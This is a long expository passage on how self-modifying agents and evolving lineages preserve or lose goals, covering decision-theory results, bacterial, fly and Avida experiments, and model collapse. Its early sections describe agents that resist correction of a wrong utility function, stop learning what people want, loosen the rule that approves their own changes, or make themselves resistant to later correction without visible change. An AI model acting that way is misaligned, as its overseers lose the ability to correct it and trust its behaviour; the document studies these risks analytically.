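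One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. A certain command would replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum value of 1 to everything. To add some numbers, say that the program wins 60% of its games now and would win 10% if it no longer cared which moves it made. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the next game as follows:

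| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to play | Value without the change | Value with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | Old or new | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Old | Old | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Old | New | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change. The hedonistic agent makes the change because it will be fully satisfied afterwards. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it ignores that its future moves will get worse, and it might make the change by accident.

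For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if the first policy is optimal, every later policy also acts optimally by the original utility function. A successor that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value than a copy of the present agent, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. An optimal agent therefore never chooses that successor, and the same reasoning applies to the successor it does choose. Hibbard's weaker 2012 result showed that an optimal policy without self-modification exists, but an agent might follow a different optimal policy. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily. An optimal agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that makes the same decisions, and can choose successors that would act badly only in situations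 that never arise.

The theorem implies some problems for designers. If they specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. If the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to stop learning. The agent may also remove its own habit of exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. The theorem does not rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that it appears to win, since that would leave its utility function unchanged.

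In terms of natural selection, the theorem describes a lineage that passes on its goals unchanged. It assumes that the agent always finds the best action.

### How small errors grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) drop the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational and show that even a nearly perfect agent can eventually lose its goals entirely.

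They use the same model. At each step the agent earns a utility between 0 and 1, and it multiplies utility that lies k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The most it can earn in total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. They then consider four imperfections:

- An agent with *imperfect optimisation* chooses actions whose expected discounted utility may be up to ε below the best possible.
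- A *misaligned* agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε per step.
- An *ignorant* agent makes predictions whose probabilities are wrong by up to ε.
- An *impatient* agent discounts the future too heavily.

To see whether an agent deteriorates, they measure how much of the attainable value it loses from step t onwards, as someone living at step t would count it. Only imperfect optimisation lets this loss grow with time. The bound on the loss is

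min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t − 1) × δ at the first step. The first agent's choice is acceptable as long as this discounted loss is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t − 1). With γ = 0.9, the permitted loss grows by about 11% per step until it reaches the most the agent could lose.

Tětek and colleagues construct a lineage that comes close to the bound. Each agent takes either a useful action, with utility 1, or a useless one, with utility 0, and chooses the next agent in a fixed series. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first 44 agents take the useful action and all later ones take the useless action. Discounted to the first step, the lost utility is only 0.097, less than 1% of the possible 10. The first agent therefore counts as nearly optimal, even though the series it starts eventually stops producing any utility.

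| Step | Value lost from this step on by the lineage | Most that a misaligned agent can lose (ε = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 21 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 31 | 2.29 | 0.10 |
| 41 | 6.56 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

The misaligned agent's loss stays constant because it optimises perfectly. By its own slightly wrong standard, any successor with a different standard would do worse, so it passes on the same error. It may overrate a poor action by ε and underrate a good one by ε, so it can lose up to 2ε per step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in total. The losses of ignorant and impatient agents stay constant for the same reason, but they can still be large. An agent whose predictions are off by 1% can lose up to about 1.65 of the possible 10, far more than the 0.1 that the imperfect optimiser loses at first. But the imperfect optimiser's bound passes 1.65 at step 28 and keeps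 rising.

An agent that optimises imperfectly but cannot modify itself does not have this problem, provided it is nearly optimal in every situation it reaches. At step 45 it would choose again with the same decision procedure and could lose at most 0.1 from then on. An agent that can modify itself may by then have replaced the procedure that kept the error small.

Agents that discount the future more heavily deteriorate sooner. If the initial error is 1% of the attainable value, all of that value can be lost by step 8 with a discount factor of 0.5, step 45 with 0.9 and step 460 with 0.99. This doesn't matter to someone who really values the future that little. But designers often use discounting only to make long-term planning easier to compute, and they would still care about what happens at step 45.

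These are worst cases. An agent can choose the ruinous series but doesn't have to, and Tětek and colleagues leave analysing random optimisation errors to future work. They also assume that no human corrects the agent. An agent that knew about its own errors might be more cautious about modifying itself, but it would have to reason about this with the same imperfect procedure.

### Changes that nobody proposes

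In Everitt's model the agent chooses among all possible changes, whereas real agents choose among the few they have thought of. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep the same language model but rewrite their *harness*, the prompts, code and tools around it. The agent looks at its failures, proposes several changes, and adopts one only if it passes a test.

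A change qualifies if it improves performance enough on tasks the agent used to fail and alters performance on the other tasks by no more than a set amount. Suppose the agent fails 40% of its tasks, and the change may shift average expected reward on the remaining 60% by up to 0.05. In the worst case, this lowers overall reward by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the gain on the failed tasks must raise it by more than 0.03.

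If each independent proposal qualifies with probability P, the chance that the agent adopts a qualified change after N proposals is at most

1 − (1 − P)^N

A test can select a good change only if one has been proposed, so the chance of success is at most the chance that at least one proposal is good. If each proposal independently has a 2% chance of being good, ten proposals include a good one about 18% of the time. It takes 35 proposals to get above 50%, and 149 to reach 95%. If the proposals are all variations on one idea, ten may be hardly better than one.

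More proposals also give bad changes more chances to pass. A test that wrongly accepts 1% of unqualified changes will let at least one through in about 9% of these pools of ten, while about 18% of the pools contain a good change. A stricter test would let fewer bad changes through, but only more or better proposals can raise the 18%, so the quality of directed variation limits what even a perfect selector can achieve.

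The test stops being useful when the agent is already very good. Suppose the agent fails 10% of its tasks, the permitted shift on the others is 0.05, and measurement errors add up to 0.05. The rule cannot approve any further improvement once expected reward reaches 1 − 0.045 − 0.05 = 0.905, because the remaining gains are too small to outweigh the possible losses and errors. This resembles the drift barrier, where improvements become too small for selection to act on. But the ceiling depends partly on the rule. Cai and colleagues show that a test that measures each candidate's actual losses on old tasks, instead of assuming the worst case, can approve changes beyond it.

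In one constructed case, the first change improves the agent but leaves it unable to propose another good one. An agent that judges changes only by their immediate benefit would accept that first change.

### Losing the ability to learn

A change can also damage an agent's ability to learn from evidence. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes an agent that can enlarge the set of rules it can learn. In the paper's example, the agent sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and it can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score.

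A higher degree lets the polynomial change sign more often, so its best fit to the existing data never gets worse. With degree 19, it can reproduce any labelling of 20 different points, even one chosen by coin tosses. A perfect fit to 20 examples then gives no assurance that the rule will work on the next one. The largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way is its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.

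Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if all the rules it could ever reach through self-modification, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is infinite, changing the training method does not restore the guarantee. The guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, so an agent without it may still learn well in practice. The theorem applies only when the source never changes, so it does not cover the fluctuating environments in which inherited information goes out of date.

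Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and stays within a fixed limit on capacity. With high probability, every accepted change is then a real improvement. The number of accepted changes is also limited. For example, if the error rate starts at 30%, cannot fall below 10%, and must fall by at least two percentage points with each change, the agent can make at most ten changes.

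The guarantee fails if the agent can edit the rule that decides which changes to accept. The agent has a reason to loosen this rule, because a looser rule would allow changes that look better immediately. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit of the rule to preserve the capacity limit. They acknowledge that the last option raises the question of what would protect that requirement, and do not claim to have solved this problem.

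*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to human control. Human feedback and written principles can correct an agent only while it can still learn from them. An agent could therefore make a change to itself that leaves its present behaviour the same but makes later correction ineffective, and tests of behaviour alone would not detect it.

### What is left to selection

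An agent may accept any successor it judges good enough, but these successors may reproduce at different rates. Suppose 1% of a population has adopted a change that the agents consider harmless, and the change gives its carriers 2% more successors per generation. After about 232 generations, half the population will have it, although no agent judged it to be an improvement.

Selection can also act on losses that agents overlook because they discount the future. The lineage exponent weights early and late generations equally, so if agents earn successors by doing useful work, a lineage that stops working at step 45 will lose to one that continues. If agents earn successors in some other way, selection may instead spread the errors that lead away from the original goal. The values of a competing population could then drift even though every agent in it tried to preserve its own values.

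## Experiments with bacteria, flies and self-copying programs

The theory of selection on error and inherited information makes predictions that biologists can test on lineages they control. Bacteria go through several generations a day, flies can learn, and self-copying programs leave a complete record of their ancestry. The oldest of these experiments tested whether mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful.

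### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a culture of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a few cells usually survive and grow into resistant colonies. In the early 1940s nobody knew whether contact with the virus made those cells resistant or they had already mutated before it. Luria and Delbrück found a way to tell without observing any mutations. They spread bacteria on plates covered with the virus T1 and counted the colonies that grew. *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* describes how they took some samples from one culture and others from many cultures grown separately.

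If contact with the virus gives each cell the same small, independent chance of becoming resistant, the variance in the number of survivors between cultures should equal the mean. Mutations that occur during growth give a different pattern, because an early mutant has time to multiply.

Suppose a culture grows from one cell to 1,024 in ten doublings, and each new cell has a 1 in 1,024 chance of mutating to resistance. A mutation in the last doubling leaves one resistant cell, while a mutation four doublings earlier leaves 16. Early doublings produce fewer new cells and so fewer mutations, but each mutation leaves more descendants. Each doubling therefore contributes one resistant cell on average, for a mean of ten. The variance depends on the square of the number of resistant cells each mutation leaves, so earlier doublings contribute more to it. From the last doubling to the first, the contributions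 are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which add up to 1,023, or about a hundred times the mean.

In one of Luria and Delbrück's experiments, 11 of 20 separate cultures had no bacteria resistant to the virus, while three had 35, 64 and 107. The mean was about 11 and the variance roughly 700, whereas samples from a single culture varied about as much as chance alone would produce. The mutations had therefore occurred before the bacteria met the virus, not in response to it.

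The share of cultures without survivors also gives a mutation rate. If cultures have m mutations on average, a share e^(−m) of them has none. Eleven of the 20 cultures, or 55%, had no survivors, so m is about 0.6. Dividing m by the number of cells in a culture gives the mutation rate per cell.

The result covers one kind of resistance in one strain. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that a different strain might have given results that were harder to interpret, because biologists have since discovered other ways in which bacteria resist viruses. *A Frameshift Mutation in wcaJ Associated with Phage Resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* contrasts chance mutation with CRISPR, a system that stores fragments of a virus's DNA in the bacterium's own genome, which helps the cell and its descendants recognise that virus. This is directed variation, so even in living things,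 not all variation is blind. The test needs only a count of successes in lineages that developed separately, and researchers modelled a 2026 test of AI agents on it.

### The dispute over directed mutation

In 1988 John Cairns and his colleagues pointed out that the fluctuation test could not have detected mutations that arise in response to a slower threat, because the virus kills sensitive cells before they can respond. They instead starved *E. coli* that could not digest lactose, on plates where lactose was the only food. Mutants that could digest it kept appearing for days, although the starving cells were hardly dividing. The group saw no such build-up when lactose was missing, and suggested that cells might have some way of choosing which mutations to make.

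Later experiments removed most of the support for this idea. Patricia Foster and a group led by Susan Rosenberg examined other genes in starving cells of a related strain and found mutations there too, including some unrelated to lactose. On this account, starvation raises the mutation rate in at least some cells, and the useful mutations stand out because only they let a cell grow into a colony. John Roth and his colleagues argued that the mutation rate need not rise much. In the strain used in most later work, the faulty gene still worked slightly, so cells with extra copies of it could grow slowly, and each extra copy was another place where a mutation could repair the gene.

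Biologists kept arguing about the mechanism, but neither explanation requires cells to produce the mutation they need. If Foster and Rosenberg are right, starvation is a cue that affects when cells mutate but not which mutations help.

### Mutators in the flask and the mouse

In 1988, Richard Lenski began the longest-running test of how mutation rates evolve, with 12 identical populations of *E. coli* that grow on a limited supply of sugar. Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Lenski reported in 1997 that three of the 12 had become mutators within 10,000 generations, which they attributed to hitchhiking. The number later rose to six. According to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, these populations had lost part of their DNA repair and mutated about 100 times as often as their ancestor. *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes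 in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* notes that they also tend to adapt faster than the others.

Most of the mutator lineages later evolved lower mutation rates. In a 2013 paper, Sébastien Wielgoss and his colleagues traced how this happened in one population. A defect in one repair gene had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Two separate lineages then acquired mutations in another repair gene that lowered the rate by 40 to 60%, and both spread. The population had already acquired most of the large improvements available to it, so a high mutation rate was now mainly harmful. This fits the reduction principle, which leads one to expect that selection will start to favor lower mutation rates as a population approaches equilibrium. Even after the reduction, the rate was still about 60 to 90 times the ancestral rate.

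Antoine Giraud and his colleagues found a similar sequence in living animals in 2001. They introduced mutator and normal strains of *E. coli* into mice that had no gut bacteria. The mutators did better at first because they adapted to the gut sooner, but this advantage disappeared once the bacteria had adapted. Meanwhile, the mutators had accumulated mutations that made no difference in the gut but were often harmful elsewhere. They competed less well when the bacteria had to move to new mice.

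The damage that Giraud found stays hidden until the environment changes, and it is uneven. In Lenski's populations, mutators tend to lose unused abilities to digest other foods faster than normal strains do. But a comparison of all 12 populations across 15 antibiotics, after 50,000 generations, found no significant difference between mutators and normal strains in the loss of unused antibiotic resistance.

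Lenski's experiment also shows directly that an agent's own fitness can differ from the success of its line. Two strains whose descendants eventually took over one population were at first less fit than two strains that later died out. When the researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples many times, the eventual winners again tended to gain more fitness. An early mutation in the losing strains had apparently made later improvements less useful to them.

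### Selection for the ability to change back

A mutator's genes all mutate more often, including the ones that already work. Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), asked whether selection could instead make useful mutations more common. They worked with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms that each create conditions favoring the other. One form makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of the liquid. Mutants that make no cellulose can then live off the mat. They use up the oxygen in the liquid, which gives an advantage to new mat-makers at the surface.

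Each lineage had to switch form repeatedly by mutation, with six days to produce cells without cellulose and three days to produce mat-makers. A single colony of the new form then founded the next culture, so each switch needed a fresh mutation. If a lineage failed, the team replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Four groups of eight lineages went through this treatment in a three-year experiment.

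Two of the groups became ordinary mutators, and their mutation rates rose throughout the genome to about 300 and 350 times what they had been. Another group died out at its 48th switch. In the remaining group, the general mutation rate did not rise, but one short stretch of DNA came to mutate about 10,000 times as often as it had in the ancestor.

This stretch is seven letters long and lies near the start of a gene that suppresses cellulose production. Cells read the gene three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven letters garbles everything after it and disables the gene, which turns the cell into a mat-maker. Losing the extra copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more, because the total of 21 extra letters is divisible by three. Repeated sequences also make the copying machinery slip more often, so each added copy makes the next change more likely.

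Once lineages began to use this mechanism, the share that died out at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. At those rates, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches rises from about 5% to 35%.

The ability to switch arose as a by-product of earlier mutations, not through selection for its later usefulness. Before the repeat spread, 24 mutations had occurred in or just ahead of the gene, alternately disabling and restoring it. Each one succeeded because it gave the cell the form it needed at the time. Several restored the gene's effect by making the cell read it more often, until cells read it 30 times as much as the ancestor did. Reading a gene more often also makes copying slips more common. Lineages that happened to gain the ability to switch then replaced those that did not.

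In a follow-up, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, cut the population size to a thirtieth and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Every lineage that made the first switch by losing its extra copy died out at the second. The survivors descended from lineages that had gained copies, and after ten switches they carried eight extra copies on average and as many as 16. In the main experiment, switching early also left a lineage more time to improve in other ways. Switches that used the repeat came with an additional mutation 21% of the time, against 6% for other switches in the same phase, and some of these additional mutations raised fitness.

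The repeat grows and shrinks whether or not a switch would help the cell at that moment, so the variation is still blind in that sense. But the repeat concentrates mutations on two forms that worked in the past. The lineage passes on information about its environments as a high mutation rate at one site, while the cell still copies the rest of its genome accurately.

*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats the experiment as proof that the ability to evolve can itself evolve. One clear case is enough to prove that, though it reveals little about how often it happens. Only one of the four groups found the local solution, and Barnett and colleagues call their own regime "contrived". All four groups would have died out early if the team had not let surviving lineages replace the failed ones. Such strict selection among lineages is probably rare in nature,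 although disease-causing bacteria may face something like it when they must keep evading an immune system. Someone who breeds programs could easily arrange it by discarding every lineage that cannot readapt when old tasks return.

### Learning and inborn preference in flies

The bacteria in these experiments cannot look at their surroundings before they mutate. Flies can learn from experience, so researchers can use them to test when a lineage should rely on present information instead of inherited preferences. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) report that theorists agree the answer depends on how predictable the environment is and how fast it changes. However, nobody knows how predictable a wild species' environment was during its evolution, or how fast it changed.

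Experimental evolution avoids the difficulty because the experimenter sets the conditions of selection. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept populations for 51 generations under conditions meant to favour learning. Flies could lay eggs on either of two foods, one of which at first contained bitter quinine. Flies that still avoided this food hours after the quinine was gone contributed more offspring to the next generation. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies were clearly better at avoiding it. They also did better with foods their ancestors had never encountered, so they had evolved a better ability to learn and not merely a new dislike.

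That experiment shows that learning can evolve, but not under what conditions it should. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, separately varied two kinds of reliability that earlier discussions of "change" had often conflated: how consistently the same choice was right from one generation to the next, and how consistently a fly's own experience indicated the right choice. Flies evolved better learning where experience was the more reliable guide, and an inborn preference where the right choice rarely changed. These results agree with the models of copying and cues.

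The two researchers also tested whether selection can shape what flies learn easily. *Origins of Knowledge* describes how they paired quinine with a colour or a smell over dozens of generations. When smell reliably signalled quinine and colour did not, flies became better at learning from the smell and worse at learning from the colour. When colour was the reliable signal, the reverse happened. Inherited information can therefore include which cues to attend to, as well as which action to take.

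Predictability also affects traits other than learning. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* found that flies in predictably changing temperatures evolved to survive heat better, while flies in unpredictably changing temperatures evolved to reproduce differently.

Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved fly populations when it shut down during the pandemic, according to the *experimental evolution of cognition* page on its website, Cognition on the Wing. The laboratory can still analyse the data, but testing such flies again would first require dozens of generations of selection.

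### Survival of the flattest in Avida

Avida is a virtual world in which short programs copy themselves one instruction at a time. The copying sometimes goes wrong, and each new program overwrites another, so programs that copy themselves faster tend to take over. A program can also earn extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers it receives. Researchers have to measure each program's fitness from how fast it reproduces, because nobody assigns it.

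Claus Wilke and his colleagues used Avida in 2001 to test whether a slower program that withstands mutations better can beat a faster one. They took 40 ancestors and started two populations from each, one with a mutation rate four times as high as the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-rate population copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as its counterpart from the high-rate population. The group then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at various mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough, because mutations did less damage to it. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that other researchers later extended these experiments to viruses that infect bacteria.

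Genetic robustness need not prevent adaptation. In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, Elena and Sanjuán (2008) placed programs with different degrees of robustness in new environments. In simple environments, the more robust programs adapted better in the long run.

### Mutation rates that settle too low

Survival of the flattest concerns which design wins at a given mutation rate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) asked whether selection would find the best mutation rate if programs could inherit and alter it. To find the best rate, they first ran populations of 3,600 programs for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed rates, with 50 runs at each. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per program per generation, a rate at which only about 1% of copies are exact.

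They then let the rate evolve, starting either above or below the best value. In both cases, the rate ended far below that value. The table gives average final fitness relative to the ancestor. Since each logical operation a program performs doubles its speed, the last column converts the figures into doublings.

| Mutation rate per program | Final fitness, as a power of ten | Equivalent doublings |
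|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

In populations that started at the high mutation rate, the rate fell past the best long-term value. Clune and colleagues showed why by taking identical programs, giving some the best long-term rate and others no mutations at all, and having them compete directly. The programs without mutations could no longer improve, yet they drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. Over the first 50 generations, harmful mutations lowered fitness more than beneficial ones raised it. The best long-term rate gave the highest fitness only after about 230 generations, long after the programs with that rate had died out in the competitions.

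Clune and colleagues traced the failure to how fitness varied among possible programs. They built a simpler version in which fitness depended only on how many of a program's ten instructions were of a certain kind, and reversed the preference every 300 generations. When every step towards the new optimum raised fitness, evolved mutation rates came close to the best value. Then they inserted a valley, a range of intermediate designs with the lowest possible fitness. Wider valleys required higher mutation rates, because a program had to change several instructions at once to cross them, but the evolved rates fell.

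Low mutation rates appear to spread during the wait for a beneficial mutation. In one competition, half the programs had the best mutation rate and half had a quarter of that rate. When all started on the near side of a wide valley, the low-rate programs took over in 24 of 250 runs. When one high-rate program started on the far side, so that its line did not have to wait, the low-rate programs never took over. A lower mutation rate also lengthens the wait before the next crossing, which gives even lower rates time to spread.

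Some conditions favoured high mutation rates. The programs reproduced asexually, so a high mutation rate could spread along with the beneficial mutations it produced, and they never ran out of possible improvements. But accurate copying carried no penalty in this version of Avida. Clune and colleagues expect that such a penalty would raise the evolved rate, but that the rate would reach the best value only by luck. They advise engineers who use evolution on hard problems to fix a high mutation rate instead of letting the rate evolve.

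### Programs in changing environments

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) later used Avida to test whether recurring changes in the environment can preserve the capacity to adapt (*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*). They evolved programs of 100 instructions for about 30,000 generations. Environment A gave extra processor time for some logical tasks and penalised others, and environment B did the opposite, so no program could do well in both.

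After each run, the team took the most common program and built every version of it that differs by one or two instructions. With 25 possible replacements at each position, there are 2,500 single mutants and 3,093,750 double mutants. They then counted how many of these mutants were perfectly adapted to the other environment.

| Environment | Median number of mutants adapted to the other state |
|---|---|
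| Always A | 1 |
| A and B alternate about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| A and B alternate about every 30 generations | 45,802 |
| Random mixture of rewarded tasks, about every 30 generations | 16 |

When programs evolved under a switch between two environments every 30 generations, about 1.5% of all their mutants were suited to the other environment. One or two changes could turn one kind of design into the other. The effect disappeared when the rewarded tasks changed at random. Programs that evolved under regular switching carry information about the environments their ancestors met, which is useful only if those environments return.

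In further experiments the mutation rate could evolve too. Starting from one mutation per ten copies, populations whose environment switched every 30 generations ended at about one per 11, while those in a constant environment ended at about one per 1,400. Kumawat and colleagues conclude that selection can find good mutation rates in suitable fluctuating environments, despite the earlier failures.

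The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Clune and colleagues measured which mutation rate gives the highest long-run fitness, while Kumawat and colleagues compared the evolved rate with the one that yields the most mutants suited to the other environment. The evolved rates also depended on the starting rates. Populations that began with one mutation per hundred copies ended at about one in 53, roughly a fifth of the rate in the other group. Fluctuation kept mutation rates from collapsing, but the populations had not all reached the same best rate.

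A final test gave the evolved programs 127 tasks that none of their ancestors had met. Being near the old boundary did not help. Programs that had evolved their mutation rates in the 30-generation regime went on to perform about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor and 18 for programs from an environment that switched every three generations. Transplanting the evolved rates into programs that had evolved at a fixed rate produced the same differences. A high mutation rate helped programs adapt to new environments, while inherited information helped when earlier environments returned.

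The Avida programs in this study could not sense their environment or exchange code, and the rewards ruled out all-round designs. Kumawat and colleagues caution that, in the strictest case, the results may apply only to large asexual populations with high mutation rates.

### Neural networks that copy their own code

The programs in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) have to learn to copy their own code, whereas Avida's programs have instructions that copy it directly. Each program trains a small neural network to output the program's source text. When the network succeeds, the program launches two offspring with slightly altered settings, such as the learning rate and the number of neurons. At most 16 programs can run at once, and when the system is full, each new program replaces the oldest.

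Programs in this system succeed only by learning quickly, although no rule scores them for speed. The first programs took 175 seconds on average to produce a copy, and after 500 programs the average had fallen to 41 seconds. The learning rate had risen from 0.001 to about 0.015, and the number of neurons per layer from 16 to about 31.

The experiment allowed only a few numerical settings to change, so the programs could not find a new way of learning. A person who knew what the learning rate does could have made much of the improvement by hand. Older self-copying programs could change in more ways. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, some programs evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying code, and others then evolved to exploit the parasites. Harris's model leaves out such interactions.

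### Results that depend on blind, small changes

Of these results, Clune's could be the easiest for self-modifying agents to avoid. Mutation rates fell because programs had to wait a long time for several random changes to occur together. An agent that rewrites a whole function at once can cross a fitness valley in one step, and if it has some idea of what is on the other side, the wait may be short. The competitions in which one program started on the far side of the valley suggest that low mutation rates would then rarely win.

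The disadvantages of being a mutator and the advantage of flat designs arise mainly because changes are made blindly and most do harm. Both matter less to agents whose changes usually help. But they can matter more to agents that make large changes, since a large careless rewrite can do more damage than a mutation.

Living near a boundary is an advantage only when changes are small. An Avida program can return to an old design only if that design is a mutation or two away, whereas an agent with an archive can restore it however much the agent has changed since. The repeat in *Pseudomonas* likewise helps organisms that have no record of what their ancestors did. The selection that produced the repeat can also act on self-modifying agents when their lineages differ in how well they readapt and a rule replaces those that fail.

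The fly experiments compare the reliability of two sources of information. That comparison is the same for an agent that plans its changes, so the experiments do not depend on how variation arises. The fluctuation test was designed to detect whether variation is blind, so it does not presuppose blindness.

Blind change may also matter more to planning agents than their abilities suggest. In Avida, inherited information did not help programs with the 127 new tasks, and programs that mutated more did better. An agent has less to guide its changes when it faces a problem unlike any its predecessors solved, so results from blind mutation are most likely to apply in that situation.

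## How errors accumulate when models are trained on their predecessors' output

Avida's programs inherit code, but a language model can also inherit from an earlier model through text. Some of the text a model generates ends up in the training data of later models, so each successor in this kind of lineage learns from a sample of its predecessor's output. This inheritance is imperfect because a finite sample never matches its source exactly. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*. An agent that edits its own code while its language model stays fixed does not have this problem.

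### Refitting a bell curve

The simplest such lineage consists of bell curves, or Gaussians, each described by a mean and a variance. Each generation draws n samples from the current curve and fits a new one to them. The usual estimate of the variance, the maximum-likelihood estimate, is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too low on average:

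expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, so about 37% of it remains after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, 99% remains after the same number of generations.

Because the variance is multiplied by a random factor in each generation, a typical lineage keeps less of it than this average, just as typical long-run growth falls below average growth. With n = 100, the typical lineage keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 generations. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but the typical lineage still falls to about 36%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance shrinks to zero with either estimate, over a number of generations roughly proportional to n.

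The mean also drifts at random. If many lineages start from the same curve, then after 100 generations the variance between their means is about 63% of the original variance, which is exactly the amount the average lineage has lost. Genetic drift likewise makes isolated populations more uniform internally and more different from one another. Selection plays no part, because narrow curves have no advantage over wide ones.

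### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose a model learns how often each word occurs from 1,000 words of its predecessor's text. A word that makes up 1% of the predecessor's output has about one chance in 23,000 of being absent from the sample, while a word that makes up 0.1% has a 37% chance. If the new model reproduces the frequencies it finds, it will never produce an absent word, and neither will later models trained the same way on its output.

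A formula from Suresh and colleagues gives the chance that a word survives many such rounds, provided it makes up only a small part of the text:

| Occurrences in the original data | Still present after 10 generations | Still present after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

A word that occurs ten times as often as another lasts about ten times as long. Because real training sets are enormous, Suresh and colleagues expect relatively frequent words and phrases to take very many rounds to disappear. Rare facts are more easily lost. Unlike the loss at the error threshold, this loss requires neither copying mistakes nor fitter rivals.

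### Collapse in a language model

The first prominent demonstration was *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The paper names two sources of error besides finite sampling. A model may be too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Over the generations these errors can add up or partly cancel.

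The team used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Further training on the articles lowered the model's perplexity on them from 115 to 34. For each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), the trained model then predicted the next 64. These predictions formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which the team trained the next model, and so on for nine generations.

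Shumailov and colleagues put the loss in performance at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in runs without any original data. The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, although these models went through their data ten times instead of five. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Discouraging repetition made later generations worse.

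Later models in the lineage produced more text that was very likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Rare features of the real data were therefore disappearing while new errors appeared. The team's use of beam search probably caused part of the narrowing. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random, so even a perfect model would have passed on too few unusual sentences.

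### Replacing and accumulating data

In the runs without original data, each new dataset replaced the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep the old data and add the new. They studied a sequence of linear models, each of which predicts a number from d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples that contain random noise of variance σ². Each later model learns from examples that its predecessor labelled, with fresh noise added. For replaced data, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already derived the expected squared error of the n-th model:

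error if data are replaced = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for data that accumulate:

error if data accumulate = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the training data, so its noise shifts the model 1/i as much as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum in the second formula therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 inputs, 111 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, the first model has an error of 0.1. By the hundredth generation, the error is 10 if data are replaced but only 0.16 if they accumulate.

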